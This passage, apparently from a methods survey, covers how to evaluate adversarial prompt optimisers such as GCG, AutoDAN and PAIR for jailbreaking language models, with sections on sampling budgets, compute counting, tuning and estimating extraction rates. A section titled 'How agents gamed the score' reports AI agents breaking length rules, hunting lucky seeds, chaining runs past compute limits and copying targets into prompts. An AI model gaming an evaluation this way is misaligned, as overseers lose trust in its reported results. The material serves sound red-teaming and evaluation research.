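Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how much of a prompt search's success comes from the search and how much from repeated sampling. They ran five optimisers on 100 HarmBench requests:

- GCG.
- REINFORCE-GCG, which replaces GCG's fixed target string with rewards from a judge.
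- AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten prompts.
- BEAST, which extends several candidate prompts token by token.
- PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt.

The four target models were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two Llama models with added defences. Beyer and colleagues saved the prompt from every step and sampled outputs from it at temperature 0.7. A judge model gave each output a score from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table shows success with one sample and with 50:

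| Optimiser | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, defended | Llama 2 7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% | 1% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% | 4% → 13% | 12% → 54% |
| GCG | 25% → 73% | 32% → 65% | 3% → 12% | 6% → 37% |
| PAIR | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 12% |
| BEAST | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 4% |

The safety ranking of the models depended on the number of samples. Under GCG, Gemma looked safer than Llama 3.1 with one sample and less safe with 50. The ranking of the optimisers was more stable and, apart from ties, was the same at one sample and at 50 on each of the four models. Changing the number of samples could therefore reverse the order of two methods, but it won't necessarily do so.

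These figures also show that the chance of success varies widely between requests. If GCG had a 25% chance of success on every request to Gemma, the best-of-50 rate would be practically 100%. It was 73%, so the chance must have been close to zero on about a quarter of the requests.

Sampling takes much less computation than optimisation. One step of GCG took as much computation as about 92 samples of 256 tokens each, so 50 samples took about half the computation of one step in a 250-step run. When Beyer and colleagues held total computation fixed, shifting some of it to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. In the most favourable cases, they needed only about a hundredth of the computation to match the result of a full search with a single greedy output. It made little difference whether they drew all the samples at the end or spread them over the run.

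Comparing the best-of-50 success of each step's prompt with that of the first prompt isolates the effect of the search. In this comparison, only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts as the run went on. AutoDAN clearly improved only on the defended Llama 3 model, and BEAST only on Llama 3.1. AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompts already worked well on the two undefended models, so it had little room to improve there. A method that scores an output at every step can appear to be improving its prompt when it is mostly getting more attempts. A tester can check for this by drawing the same number of samples from the first prompt.

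The outputs fell roughly into three groups: refusals, answers that were incomplete or beside the point, and answers that fully met the request. Even GCG changed the outputs mainly by making refusals less common. Among the remaining outputs, the share that the judge counted as successes hardly changed, except on the defended Llama 2 model. REINFORCE-GCG showed the same pattern, although its rewards depend on the whole output, and Beyer and colleagues could not explain why.

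They also tried an objective designed for repeated sampling. It rewards a prompt for making the model's first token hard to predict, which leads to more varied outputs, and it uses no target string. On Llama 3.1, GCG with this objective succeeded on 29% of requests with one sample, compared with 37% for the usual objective. With 50 samples, the new objective led by 84% to 79%. That lead is only five requests, and on Gemma the usual objective was ahead with both 1 and 50 samples. The results are therefore modest evidence that an optimiser should be designed for the score used to evaluate it.

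In these experiments, the average success rate was 16.4% for a single greedy output and 14.1% for a single sample, a difference that was not statistically significant. A greedy test can therefore replace a single sample for estimating the average success rate, but it gives little idea of what 50 samples would produce. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the success rates themselves may not carry over to current systems.

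### Rates that estimate different quantities

An estimand is the exact quantity a reported number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of success rates fail because the two rates have different estimands. They compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. A larger trial would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

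Their main example comes from a study of Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the decoding settings and leaves the request unchanged. The study reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective. For each request, Generation Exploitation drew 392 outputs, eight at each of 49 settings, and counted a success if the output picked as the best of these passed the judge. GCG ran for 500 steps and then produced one output.

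With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. If every request were equally hard, a rate of 0.89 would require only about a 0.6% chance per attempt. The 0.31 for GCG is a rate for single attempts, so comparing it with 0.89 doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would give GCG 392 attempts too, by scoring outputs from 392 of the 500 prompts it visited.

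They then tested whether the decoding settings mattered by drawing 49 outputs per request at each of the 49 settings. Single-sample success stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but best-of-49 success rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests and slightly more likely on others where it had been almost impossible. Best-of-n success rose because of spread again, since the mean stayed about the same while the probabilities became less concentrated at zero.

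A search method should have to beat repeated sampling of the unmodified request, which can succeed often on its own. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and for 83% of the requests at least one output was judged a success. An earlier comparison of 17 methods on the same requests and model reported 88% for the best method and less than 60% for most of the others, though the two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model and used a stricter judge. None of the requests succeeded with one sample each, but half did with 100 samples each.

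Equal numbers of attempts do not guarantee a fair comparison either, because optimisation also takes computation. If GCG needed about as much computation as Beyer and colleagues measured on Llama 3.1, its 500 steps used as much as about 46,000 samples. It would then have used far more computation than Generation Exploitation, despite having far fewer attempts. Comparing methods at equal attempts shows which finds better prompts, while comparing them at equal computation shows which achieves more with the same resources. Both are legitimate estimands, so an experimenter should state which one is being estimated.

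Changing the response budget can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on the model Vicuna-7B. One repeatedly rewrites the request and could use up to 25 responses per request, while the other, a fictional-scenario template called DeepInception, used one. The rewriting method succeeded on 64% of requests and the template on 32%. When each method could use at most five responses, the rewriting method fell 50 percentage points behind the template. This change also reduced the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

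### Which score suits which purpose

Someone who plans to use a prompt once and accept whatever comes back should care about J at the decoding settings they will use. J is also the natural choice when nobody will pick out the best output. If the prompt has to work every time, a stricter score is the probability that all k samples succeed, which is p^k for independent samples. As the first section showed, the prompt of six ones produces 1111 in all ten samples only about 8% of the time.

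This stricter score, which requires ten successes in a row, favours methods whose success is concentrated on a few targets. Of the two methods with a mean of 0.5, the one that always succeeds on half of the targets scores 0.5, and the one that succeeds with probability 0.5 on every target scores about 0.001. Best-of-10 success ranked them in the opposite order.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, applied an all-k rule to published methods and found that success rates dropped by 12 to 24 percentage points when k rose from 1 to 10, though the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it reflects inconsistent verdicts rather than unreliable prompts. Measuring a prompt's reliability requires k new outputs rather than k verdicts.

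Best-of-n success is closer to what matters for a developer whose model has many users, with n set to the number of times people are likely to use the prompt. As with aggregate risk in the first section, a tiny chance per use can add up to a large one over many uses. Expected maximum utility is the equivalent measure when outputs are scored by degree instead of as success or failure. It also suits a single user who can recognise the best output, such as a programmer who can run tests on 50 candidate programs.

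A worst case can also be a maximum over groups of tasks rather than over samples. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) rescores stored results from AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents. By the published average, attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 2.0 (20.8%) than against GPT-4o-mini (27.2%). On each model's worst group of tasks, they succeeded more often against Gemini 2.0 (66.7%) than against GPT-4o-mini (57.1%). A developer who reports a "worst case" therefore needs to say what the maximum is taken over.

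An auditor may only need to know whether an output is possible at all. One confirmed example shows that it is, however many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism because the auditor does not claim to measure a rate. The auditor should still record the number of attempts, because one success in two samples calls for a different response from one in 10,000. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can't conclude that the output is impossible.

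### Which n to report

For one prompt and a 0-or-1 utility, reporting p is enough, since readers can calculate best-of-n success from it for any n. For a set of targets, best-of-n success also depends on how p varies across the targets, as methods A and B in the earlier example show, so the mean of p is not enough. The most useful figures to publish are the numbers of samples and successes for each target, from which readers can estimate best-of-n success at any n up to the number of samples drawn.

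A headline table should include n = 1 and at least one larger value that matches the intended use. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, ran each task four times and used those runs to report how often n attempts include at least one failure, for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts, allowing every method the same number of responses.

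When n is much smaller than 1/p, best-of-n success is about n × p, so it adds almost no information beyond the expected score. When n is much larger than 1/p, it is close to 1 for both good and mediocre prompts. At p = 0.01, best-of-n success is 0.05 for n = 5, 0.63 for n = 100 and 0.99996 for n = 1,000. A large n also gives a judge more chances to pass a bad output by mistake.

Experimenters should choose n before they see the results. Otherwise, someone comparing methods A and B could make A the winner by reporting n = 10, or B by reporting n = 20. Experimenters should also say which outputs n includes. Some optimisers sample outputs to guide the search but score only the final one, while others count every output sampled during the search as an attempt. Beyer and colleagues therefore list the number of outputs sampled during the search separately from the number scored. For example, REINFORCE-GCG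 draws three outputs at each of 500 steps under its published settings, but its reported success rate depends on just one output.

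## Setting up the test: targets, budgets and tuning

Anyone comparing prompt optimisers has to choose the targets, the conditions that all the methods share, and each method's settings. Any of these choices can affect which method performs best.

### What each kind of target tests

Random target strings test the search itself, because they have no topic or familiar phrasing to exploit and a method can succeed only by lowering the loss. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) used such targets to compare published optimisers with new ones written by AI agents, drawing each target's ten tokens uniformly from the model's vocabulary.

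Random strings also don't test the parts of a method that rely on meaning. REINFORCE-GCG beat GCG with 50 samples per prompt in the tests by Beyer and colleagues, but it came near the bottom on random strings, with an average loss of about 16 compared with 4.4 for GCG. For the random-string test, Panfilov and colleagues had replaced the judge that sets its rewards with a count of matching tokens. A sampled output rarely matches any of ten random tokens, so the rewards probably gave the search little guidance.

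Natural prompts are usually easier to recover than random ones. In tests by Skapars and colleagues, SODA recovered 79.5% of random prompts, 87.6% of prompts taken from Reddit comments and 95.7% of prompts taken from children's stories like those in the model's training data. A penalty on implausible text raised recovery to 98.1% for stories but lowered it to 75.3% for random prompts. The type of text matters even more for methods that learn from examples, which can look useless if tested only on random strings. A model trained on random text to guess prompts from 25 output tokens recovered 0.5% of random prompts, while one trained on stories recovered 29.4% of story prompts.

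When the target is a behaviour, the judge's mistakes affect the result. Experimenters often compare methods by token-forcing loss instead, which takes less compute. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this substitute on 14 optimisers, using requests that models should refuse. The ranking by loss closely matched the ranking by judged success, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports using the loss to compare methods on this kind of task, but not to judge a single prompt.

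### Targets with a known prompt

A failed search is hard to interpret because, as Skapars and colleagues point out, there may be no prompt that produces the output, the prompt may have a different length from the one the search assumed, or the search may have missed it. An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by choosing a prompt, running the model on it and giving the optimiser only the output, so that any failure is due to the optimiser.

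The success rate on such targets also helps to interpret failures on real ones. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. If it runs for 1,000 steps on a real output without success, the chance that a four-token prompt produced that output falls by an amount that depends on how likely such a prompt was beforehand. A 50% chance falls to 9%, while a 90% chance falls only to 47%. Skapars and colleagues suggest that an auditor can be 90% confident after such a failure that no four-token prompt produced the output, but this is too simple because it leaves out the starting probability.

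These tests can measure two kinds of success: finding the original prompt, or finding any prompt that works. An investigator who wants to know what a user typed needs the original, while a safety tester can usually accept any prompt. Skapars and colleagues ran SODA on outputs from random prompts of one to three tokens, using greedy decoding and only the output text. They reported how often it recovered the original, and what share of the working prompts it found were different from the original. Together, these figures imply how often it found any working prompt:

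| Output tokens given to SODA | Recovered the original | Share of working prompts that were not the original | Found any working prompt (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 98.2% | 39% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 78.6% | 27% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 48.8% | 18% |
| 25 | 14.8% | 15.0% | 17% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 0% | 17% |

A longer output is harder to reproduce, but fewer prompts can produce it. Lengthening the output therefore made SODA look better by one measure and worse by the other.

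The information the optimiser receives can also change how the methods rank. With the model's full scores for one output token, PEZ recovered 14.1% of the original prompts and GCG recovered 11.8%. With 25 tokens of text and no scores, GCG recovered 1.7% and PEZ recovered 0.9%.

### When a low loss misses the point

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a whole dataset as the target in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They gave a model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling it to love a certain animal. They then had it continue lists of numbers 10,000 times. Training another model on such numbers can pass on the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. The optimiser searched for a system prompt that made the number lists as probable as possible.

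In theory, the best answer is the true prompt, s*. If the data are plain samples from the model, the expected loss of any prompt s is

L(s) = entropy of the outputs under s* + KL(outputs under s* ‖ outputs under s)

The entropy term is the same for every s. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, is never negative and is zero when s = s*, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss. This holds only approximately for the real data, because Hu and colleagues excluded unlikely tokens when sampling and discarded badly formatted answers. Even so, the true prompt's loss shows roughly how much a method can still improve.

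They ran each method five times on each of four animals. The table shows some of the results:

| Method | Loss on held-out data | Runs whose prompt named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.523 | – |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.461 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| True prompt | 0.410 | – |

SALVE, the paper's own method, and LARGO, which it builds on, first optimise a soft prompt, a set of vectors that need not match any real tokens. They then ask the model to put the soft prompt into words. GBDA and LARGO reached similar losses, closing 63% and 69% of the gap between no prompt and the true prompt, but LARGO usually named the animal and GBDA never did. Even LARGO's lowest-loss prompt for the owl data described a love of cats.

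The failures could have come from poor implementations of GCG and the other methods, so Hu and colleagues also tried an instruction visible in the data, which was to use only the digits 6 and 7. GCG's prompts named the digits in four of five runs. OPRO, in which a language model proposes prompts and receives their scores, succeeded in all 5 runs, after 0 of 20 on the animals. These methods can therefore recover an instruction when it is visible in the data.

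All the methods chose their final prompt by its loss on the same 256 examples. Apart from OPRO, which mainly uses paid calls to another model, each of the other methods had at least as much computing time as SALVE. GCG, for example, had 4.0 GPU hours per run, against 1.5 for SALVE. However, GCG, GBDA and projected gradient descent searched for prompts of the same length as the true one, about 30 to 33 tokens, while SALVE could write up to 256 tokens, so part of its advantage in loss may come from longer prompts. GCG also ran with the default settings of a public implementation.

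### What to hold fixed

Prompt length comes first because a higher length limit gives an optimiser more prompts to choose from. In the counting model, the best six-token prompt gives 1111 a probability of 0.781 and the best 12-token prompt gives it 0.868, so allowing longer prompts can raise the result without any improvement in the search. Length also determines whether a test can separate good methods from bad ones. With the full scores of a small model, SODA recovered only 13.6% of ten-token prompts but every three-token prompt, so no later method could show an improvement on the three-token prompts.

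All the methods also need the same list of allowed tokens. Access to the control tokens that mark the parts of a conversation gives a search options that an ordinary user lacks. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits a given text in one standard way, but an optimiser can assemble tokens in other ways. Panfilov and colleagues note that some of the prompts they found may turn into different tokens when someone converts them to text and back. If the purpose is to find text that a user could type, the experimenter should convert each prompt to text and back before scoring it.

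The starting prompt can matter as much as the optimiser. *ADAPT* (2026) used GCG to look for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. Runs that started from text generated by a language model consistently reached higher activations than those that started from random tokens. Runs from the same starting prompt could also give very different results. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, for requests a model should refuse, a handwritten starting prompt more than doubled the median success rate of the same optimiser, though results varied more between runs. Methods should therefore be compared using the same starting prompts, unless choosing the starting prompt is part of the method.

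The stopping rule should specify when a run ends and which prompt it returns. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave every method the same limit on computation, but some methods, including BEAST, stopped before using a tenth of it. The poor results of those methods could reflect either weak search or unused budget. Panfilov and colleagues restarted BEAST until its budget ran out and kept the best prompt. BEAST still had an average loss of 13.6, so unused budget can't explain its weakness on random strings.

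### Counting the computation of one run

Steps are a poor unit for comparing methods, because one step of GCG scores hundreds of prompts while one step of a relaxation method may score only one. Many researchers count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that the computer performs. Panfilov and colleagues use a standard approximation for a model with N parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors:

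forward pass = 2 × N × (input tokens + output tokens)

backward pass = 4 × N × (input tokens + output tokens)

In a model with N = 7 billion, a forward pass over their benchmark's 15-token prompt and ten-token target takes 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 25 = 3.5 × 10^11 FLOPs, and a backward pass takes 7 × 10^11. With GCG's usual batch of 512 candidates, each step needs 513 forward passes, one for the gradient and 512 for the candidates, plus one backward pass. A step takes 1.80 × 10^14 FLOPs in total, so a budget of 10^17 FLOPs allows about 555 steps.

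The gradient takes less than 1% of that compute. With the same budget, a random search could score about 286,000 prompts, compared with 284,000 for GCG. A relaxation method that computes one gradient and scores one rounded prompt per step could run for about 71,000 steps. The formula somewhat overstates the compute such methods need, because its factor of 4 comes from training, where the backward pass also computes changes to the model's weights. A prompt search doesn't change the weights, so it can skip about half of the backward pass.

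If a method samples outputs during the search, those samples should count too. Drawing a ten-token output from a 15-token prompt costs about as much as scoring one candidate, while longer outputs cost much more:

| Work in each step | FLOPs per step | Steps within 10^17 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| GCG without sampling | 1.80 × 10^14 | 555 |
| GCG plus 50 samples of 10 tokens | 1.98 × 10^14 | 506 |
| GCG plus 50 samples of 256 tokens | 3.70 × 10^14 | 270 |

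One GCG step takes as much computation as about 48 of the 256-token samples here, compared with the 92 that Beyer and colleagues measured. The ratio depends on the lengths of the prompt, target and output, so experimenters need to calculate it for their own test. If a judge model reads the outputs, the total should include its computation.

Some researchers match running time instead. Skapars and colleagues allowed SODA up to 100,000 steps and gave GCG 700 steps of 700 candidates, which took a similar time in the worst case. By the formula, GCG's budget was about 23% larger than SODA's, so matching by time and matching by the formula give roughly similar budgets in this case.

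Counting is harder when methods call other models. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) compares methods that rewrite the instructions for a task, and counts how many times each one runs the task on an example. It reports that one method, GEPA, could exceed the budget because it stopped only at the end of a round, that the estimate for MIPROv2 left out the calls that proposed new prompts, and that ACE could stop early. The methods therefore had the same nominal budget but did not necessarily use the same amount of computation. A results table should show both the budget and the actual use for each method.

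### How much tuning can change

Most optimisers have settings such as the number of candidates or the size of each step. If an experimenter tunes a new method but runs the older ones with their published settings, any advantage the new method shows may come from the tuning. Hu and colleagues disclose that they under-tuned LARGO in an earlier version of their study and corrected this after trying a range of settings.

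The random-string benchmark in *Claudini* shows how large the effect can be. It includes 33 published methods, and each run used a 15-token prompt, no other input text and 10^17 FLOPs. Panfilov and colleagues removed most of the parts designed to get around refusals, so that each method only minimised the loss on the target. They then used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, to run 100 trials for each of 25 methods on Qwen-2.5-7B.

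Meanwhile, AI agents wrote new optimisers, tested them on five training targets, read the results and tried again. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, ran 100 experiments and moved from Qwen to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B as progress slowed. The agents mostly combined and retuned existing methods. The final scores came from held-out targets that the agents had not seen. These are the losses on Qwen:

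| Method | Training targets | Held-out targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Same method, tuned with Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1's best method | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.5's best method, without copying | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6's best method | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's best method | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The best published method here is I-GCG-LSGM, a version of GCG that adjusts how gradients pass through the model. Most of the methods did better on the training targets than on held-out ones. GLM-5.1's method, for example, came close to the tuned baseline on the training targets but was much worse on the held-out ones.

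These losses appear to be averages per token, since guessing uniformly from Qwen's 151,936 tokens gives a loss of 11.9 and several weak methods score about 12. If so, a loss of 0.26 on a ten-token target means the model has about a 7% chance of producing it, while a loss of 2.45 means a chance of about two in 100 billion. Tuning greatly improved the published method's score, but its prompts would still almost never make the model produce a typical target.

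Results on other models show how far the tuning carried over. All the figures below are for held-out targets, and the agents never used the last two models:

| Optimiser | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 3.69 | 4.89 | 2.05 | 2.44 | 3.43 |
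| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Claude's best method | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

With the original settings, I-GCG beats GCG by 1.00 on average. Tuning improves GCG by 1.17, which is enough to put it ahead of untuned I-GCG. When both are tuned, I-GCG leads by 0.75, so comparing tuned GCG with untuned I-GCG would have favored the wrong method.

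Tuning a method on one model can also make it worse on others. Tuning ADC, a relaxation method that narrows several blended prompts down to real tokens, on Qwen improved its results there but worsened them on all four other models. Claude's method, which builds on ADC, had the best average of the methods in the table, but on Llama-2-7B it did worse than even untuned GCG, although Claude had used that model during development.

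Panfilov and colleagues urge anyone proposing a new method to compare it with older methods tuned by an AI agent, or to tune the new method in the same way. But equal effort is hard to define. Optuna had 2,500 trials in all, while Claude had 100 experiments but could read the code and results of every earlier method. The 10^17 limit covers one run of an optimiser, but not the resources used to design it. One run of the GPT-5.5 agent, for instance, used 260 million tokens.

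The targets used for tuning should not appear in the final test. Skapars and colleagues generated one set of random prompts for tuning and another for testing, and tuned each method separately for each model. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune their 14 optimisers for each model, and list this as a limitation. In their comparison, a variant of GCG that changes only details of how it samples candidates clearly beat the original, so some differences between named methods may be due to their settings.

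### How agents gamed the score

An agent that sees only a score may find ways to raise it without improving the search. In a separate run with a single training target, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then made the prompt longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and chained runs by starting each one from the best prompt of the previous one. The best legitimate version had a training loss of about 1.19. Choosing a lucky seed cut it to 0.60, and chaining cut it to 0.028. Chaining also gets around the limit on computation, because each run builds on the results of all earlier runs.

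Testing on held-out targets revealed these tricks, because a seed or starting prompt that suits one target gives no particular advantage on another. Panfilov and colleagues found that the gains did not carry over to the held-out targets.

Testing on held-out targets cannot detect a shortcut that works for every target of the same kind. Within eight attempts at the random-string task, GPT-5.5 produced a method that copied the ten-token target into the 15-token starting prompt. This method had a loss of 0.09 on the training targets and 0.04 on the held-out ones, better than any other method. The researchers told the agent to stop using this approach and left the method out of the main comparison. When they later tried the methods on models trained to resist manipulation, the copying method did worse than the best tuned baseline, while the best methods by Claude and Kimi still did better than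 that baseline.

Copying was a valid answer under the task's rules because the prompt did make the target likely, but the result is little evidence of the search's quality. An experimenter can detect such copying by scoring the starting prompt before the search begins, and can prevent it by having the test software supply that prompt. The software should also enforce the limits on length and computation rather than rely on each optimiser to respect them.

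Making the prompt shorter than the target would leave no room for a full copy, but it would also put almost every random target out of reach. Under greedy decoding each prompt produces one output, so five-token prompts can reach fewer than one in 10^25 of the possible ten-token strings. A failed search would again be no evidence about the optimiser's quality.

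## Estimating a prompt's success from samples

Once an optimiser returns a prompt, the tester needs to know how often the prompt works. If the target is an exact string and the model's probabilities are available, the tester can compute the success rate. Otherwise, they have to draw samples and count successes, which is easy to get wrong.

### Exact strings need no sampling

Software adds the logarithms of a string's token probabilities rather than multiplying the probabilities themselves, because a product of hundreds of small numbers can be too small for a computer to represent. After a six-bit prompt with five ones, the counting model gives the tokens of 1111 probabilities of 0.786, 0.813, 0.833 and 0.85. Their logarithms add up to −0.794, so the string's probability is e^(−0.794) = 0.452. Long strings quickly become improbable. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from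 open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a 50-token string has a probability of only about 0.5% even if each token has a probability of 90%.

The token probabilities must be the ones the software samples from. Temperature changes them, and so do two common ways of cutting off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches a threshold. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The effect can be large even for the prompt with five ones:

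| Decoding settings | P(1111) | P(1110) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.452 | 0.080 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.026 |
| T = 2 | 0.216 | 0.091 |
| T = 1, top-p with threshold 0.8 | 0.786 | 0 |

With a top-p threshold of 0.8, the software keeps both tokens at the first step, because 1 has a probability of only 0.786. After a 1, the next 1 has a probability above 0.8, so the software discards 0. The output 1110 is then impossible, however many samples the tester draws. Raising the temperature to 2 makes one target more likely and the other less likely, so a tester can't correct for different settings with a single factor.

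The software applies sampling settings after the model computes its scores, so if the tester stores the scores, one pass over the prompt and target is enough to find the target's probability under any settings. This is the probability that the output begins with the target. If the output must also end there, the tester multiplies by the probability that the end-of-text token comes next.

### Probabilistic extraction of memorised text

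Hayes and colleagues used this calculation to measure memorisation. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if a model that sees its opening has a chance of at least p of producing the rest at least once in n samples. Here p is the chance the tester requires over all n samples. If p_z is the probability of success in one sample, the condition is

1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p, or n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

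The first section described a passage that greedy decoding missed. Each sample had a 16.2% chance (p_z) of producing that passage, so the probability p of producing it at least once reaches 0.5 after four samples, 0.9 after 14 and 0.999 after 40. Hayes and colleagues also drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the formula.

The main test used 10,000 examples from a collection of Enron emails in the Pythia models' training data. Each prompt was the first 50 tokens of an example, and each target was the next 50. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the targets from the model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the model with 12 billion. With top-40 sampling and enough attempts, the rates reached 9.04% and 16.07%. These sampling rates have a ceiling because top-40 sampling can never produce a passage that contains a token ranked below 40th.

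Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk when someone makes only a few attempts. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the sampled rate at p = 0.5 came close to the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts, and at p = 0.999 only after more than 169. The two measures can also rank models differently by risk. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower sampled rate at every n.

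With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage it never memorised. Hayes and colleagues tested this with emails that were not in the training data. At p = 0.9 and n = 500,000 attempts, the 2.8-billion-parameter model produced 0.3% of the unseen passages, compared with 4.4% of the training passages. Extraction rates at very large n therefore include some chance matches, but too few to explain the rate for training passages.

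### Counting successes

Calculating a prompt's exact chance of success becomes impractical when many strings count as success. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. A Llama model produced the exact continuation with probability 14.3%, but two near matches raised the total to 35.8%. More than 10^12 strings of 50 tokens differ from a given one in at most two places, which is too many to add up all their probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the most likely ones gives a lower bound, and the paper introduces a search that finds them with about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

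The general method is to draw M independent samples and count the successes, k. The estimate of p, the probability that a sample succeeds, is k/M, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). For four successes in 50 samples, the estimate is 8%. The textbook 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 0.5% to 15.5%. This approximation is poor when successes are few, and with none the interval has zero width.

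The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would. For four successes in 50, the exact interval runs from 2.2% to 19.2%.

With no successes, only the upper limit is of interest. The chance of M failures in a row is (1 − p)^M, and setting it equal to 5% gives

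p = 1 − 0.05^(1/M) ≈ 3/M

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on a prompt's success probability p at about 3/n when n samples contain no successes. A tester who sees no successes in 300 samples can therefore be 95% confident only that p is below about 1%. Some researchers use a tail probability of 2.5% instead of 5%, to match the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which changes the 3 to about 3.7. For no successes in 100 samples, the limit is 3.0% by the first convention and 3.6% by the second.

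Detecting a rare success takes far fewer samples than measuring its rate. If a prompt's success rate is 1%, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Measuring the rate takes more because the estimate's relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of successes. At a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 samples yield about ten successes and a relative error of 32%, while 100,000 samples reduce the error to 10%. Cooper and colleagues also say that reliably estimating a rate of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples. For much smaller probabilities, testers need other methods, such as importance sampling.

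All these formulas require the tester to fix M in advance. Someone who samples until the first success and reports 1/M will overestimate p on average. If p = 0.1, this estimate averages 0.256, because a success in the first few samples makes 1/M very large. A tester who doesn't want to fix M can sample until r successes, with r at least 2, and report (r − 1)/(M − 1), which equals p on average.

### Best-of-n success from stored samples

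A tester often has M stored samples from a prompt and wants to estimate the prompt's best-of-n success for some smaller n. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard estimator for programming problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They drew 200 samples per problem and estimated best-of-n success for n up to 100.

The idea is to pick n of the M stored samples at random and ask whether the group contains a success. There are C(M, n) possible groups, where C counts the ways to choose n items from M. If k samples are successes, C(M − k, n) of the groups contain none. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

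1 − C(M − k, n) / C(M, n)

Any n of the M samples, picked without looking at the results, are n independent samples from the model. The estimate from each group of n is therefore right on average, and so is the average of the estimates over all groups. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives this proof.

The obvious alternative is the plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − k/M)^n, which treats the observed rate as the true one. Take two successes in ten samples and n = 5. The group estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778, while the plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672. If p really is 0.2, the plug-in estimate happens to be exactly right in this case. Averaged over all the results that ten samples could give, it is too low:

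| Successes in ten samples | Chance of this result if p = 0.2 | Plug-in estimate | Group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| 5 or more | 0.033 | 0.969 or more | 0.996 or more |
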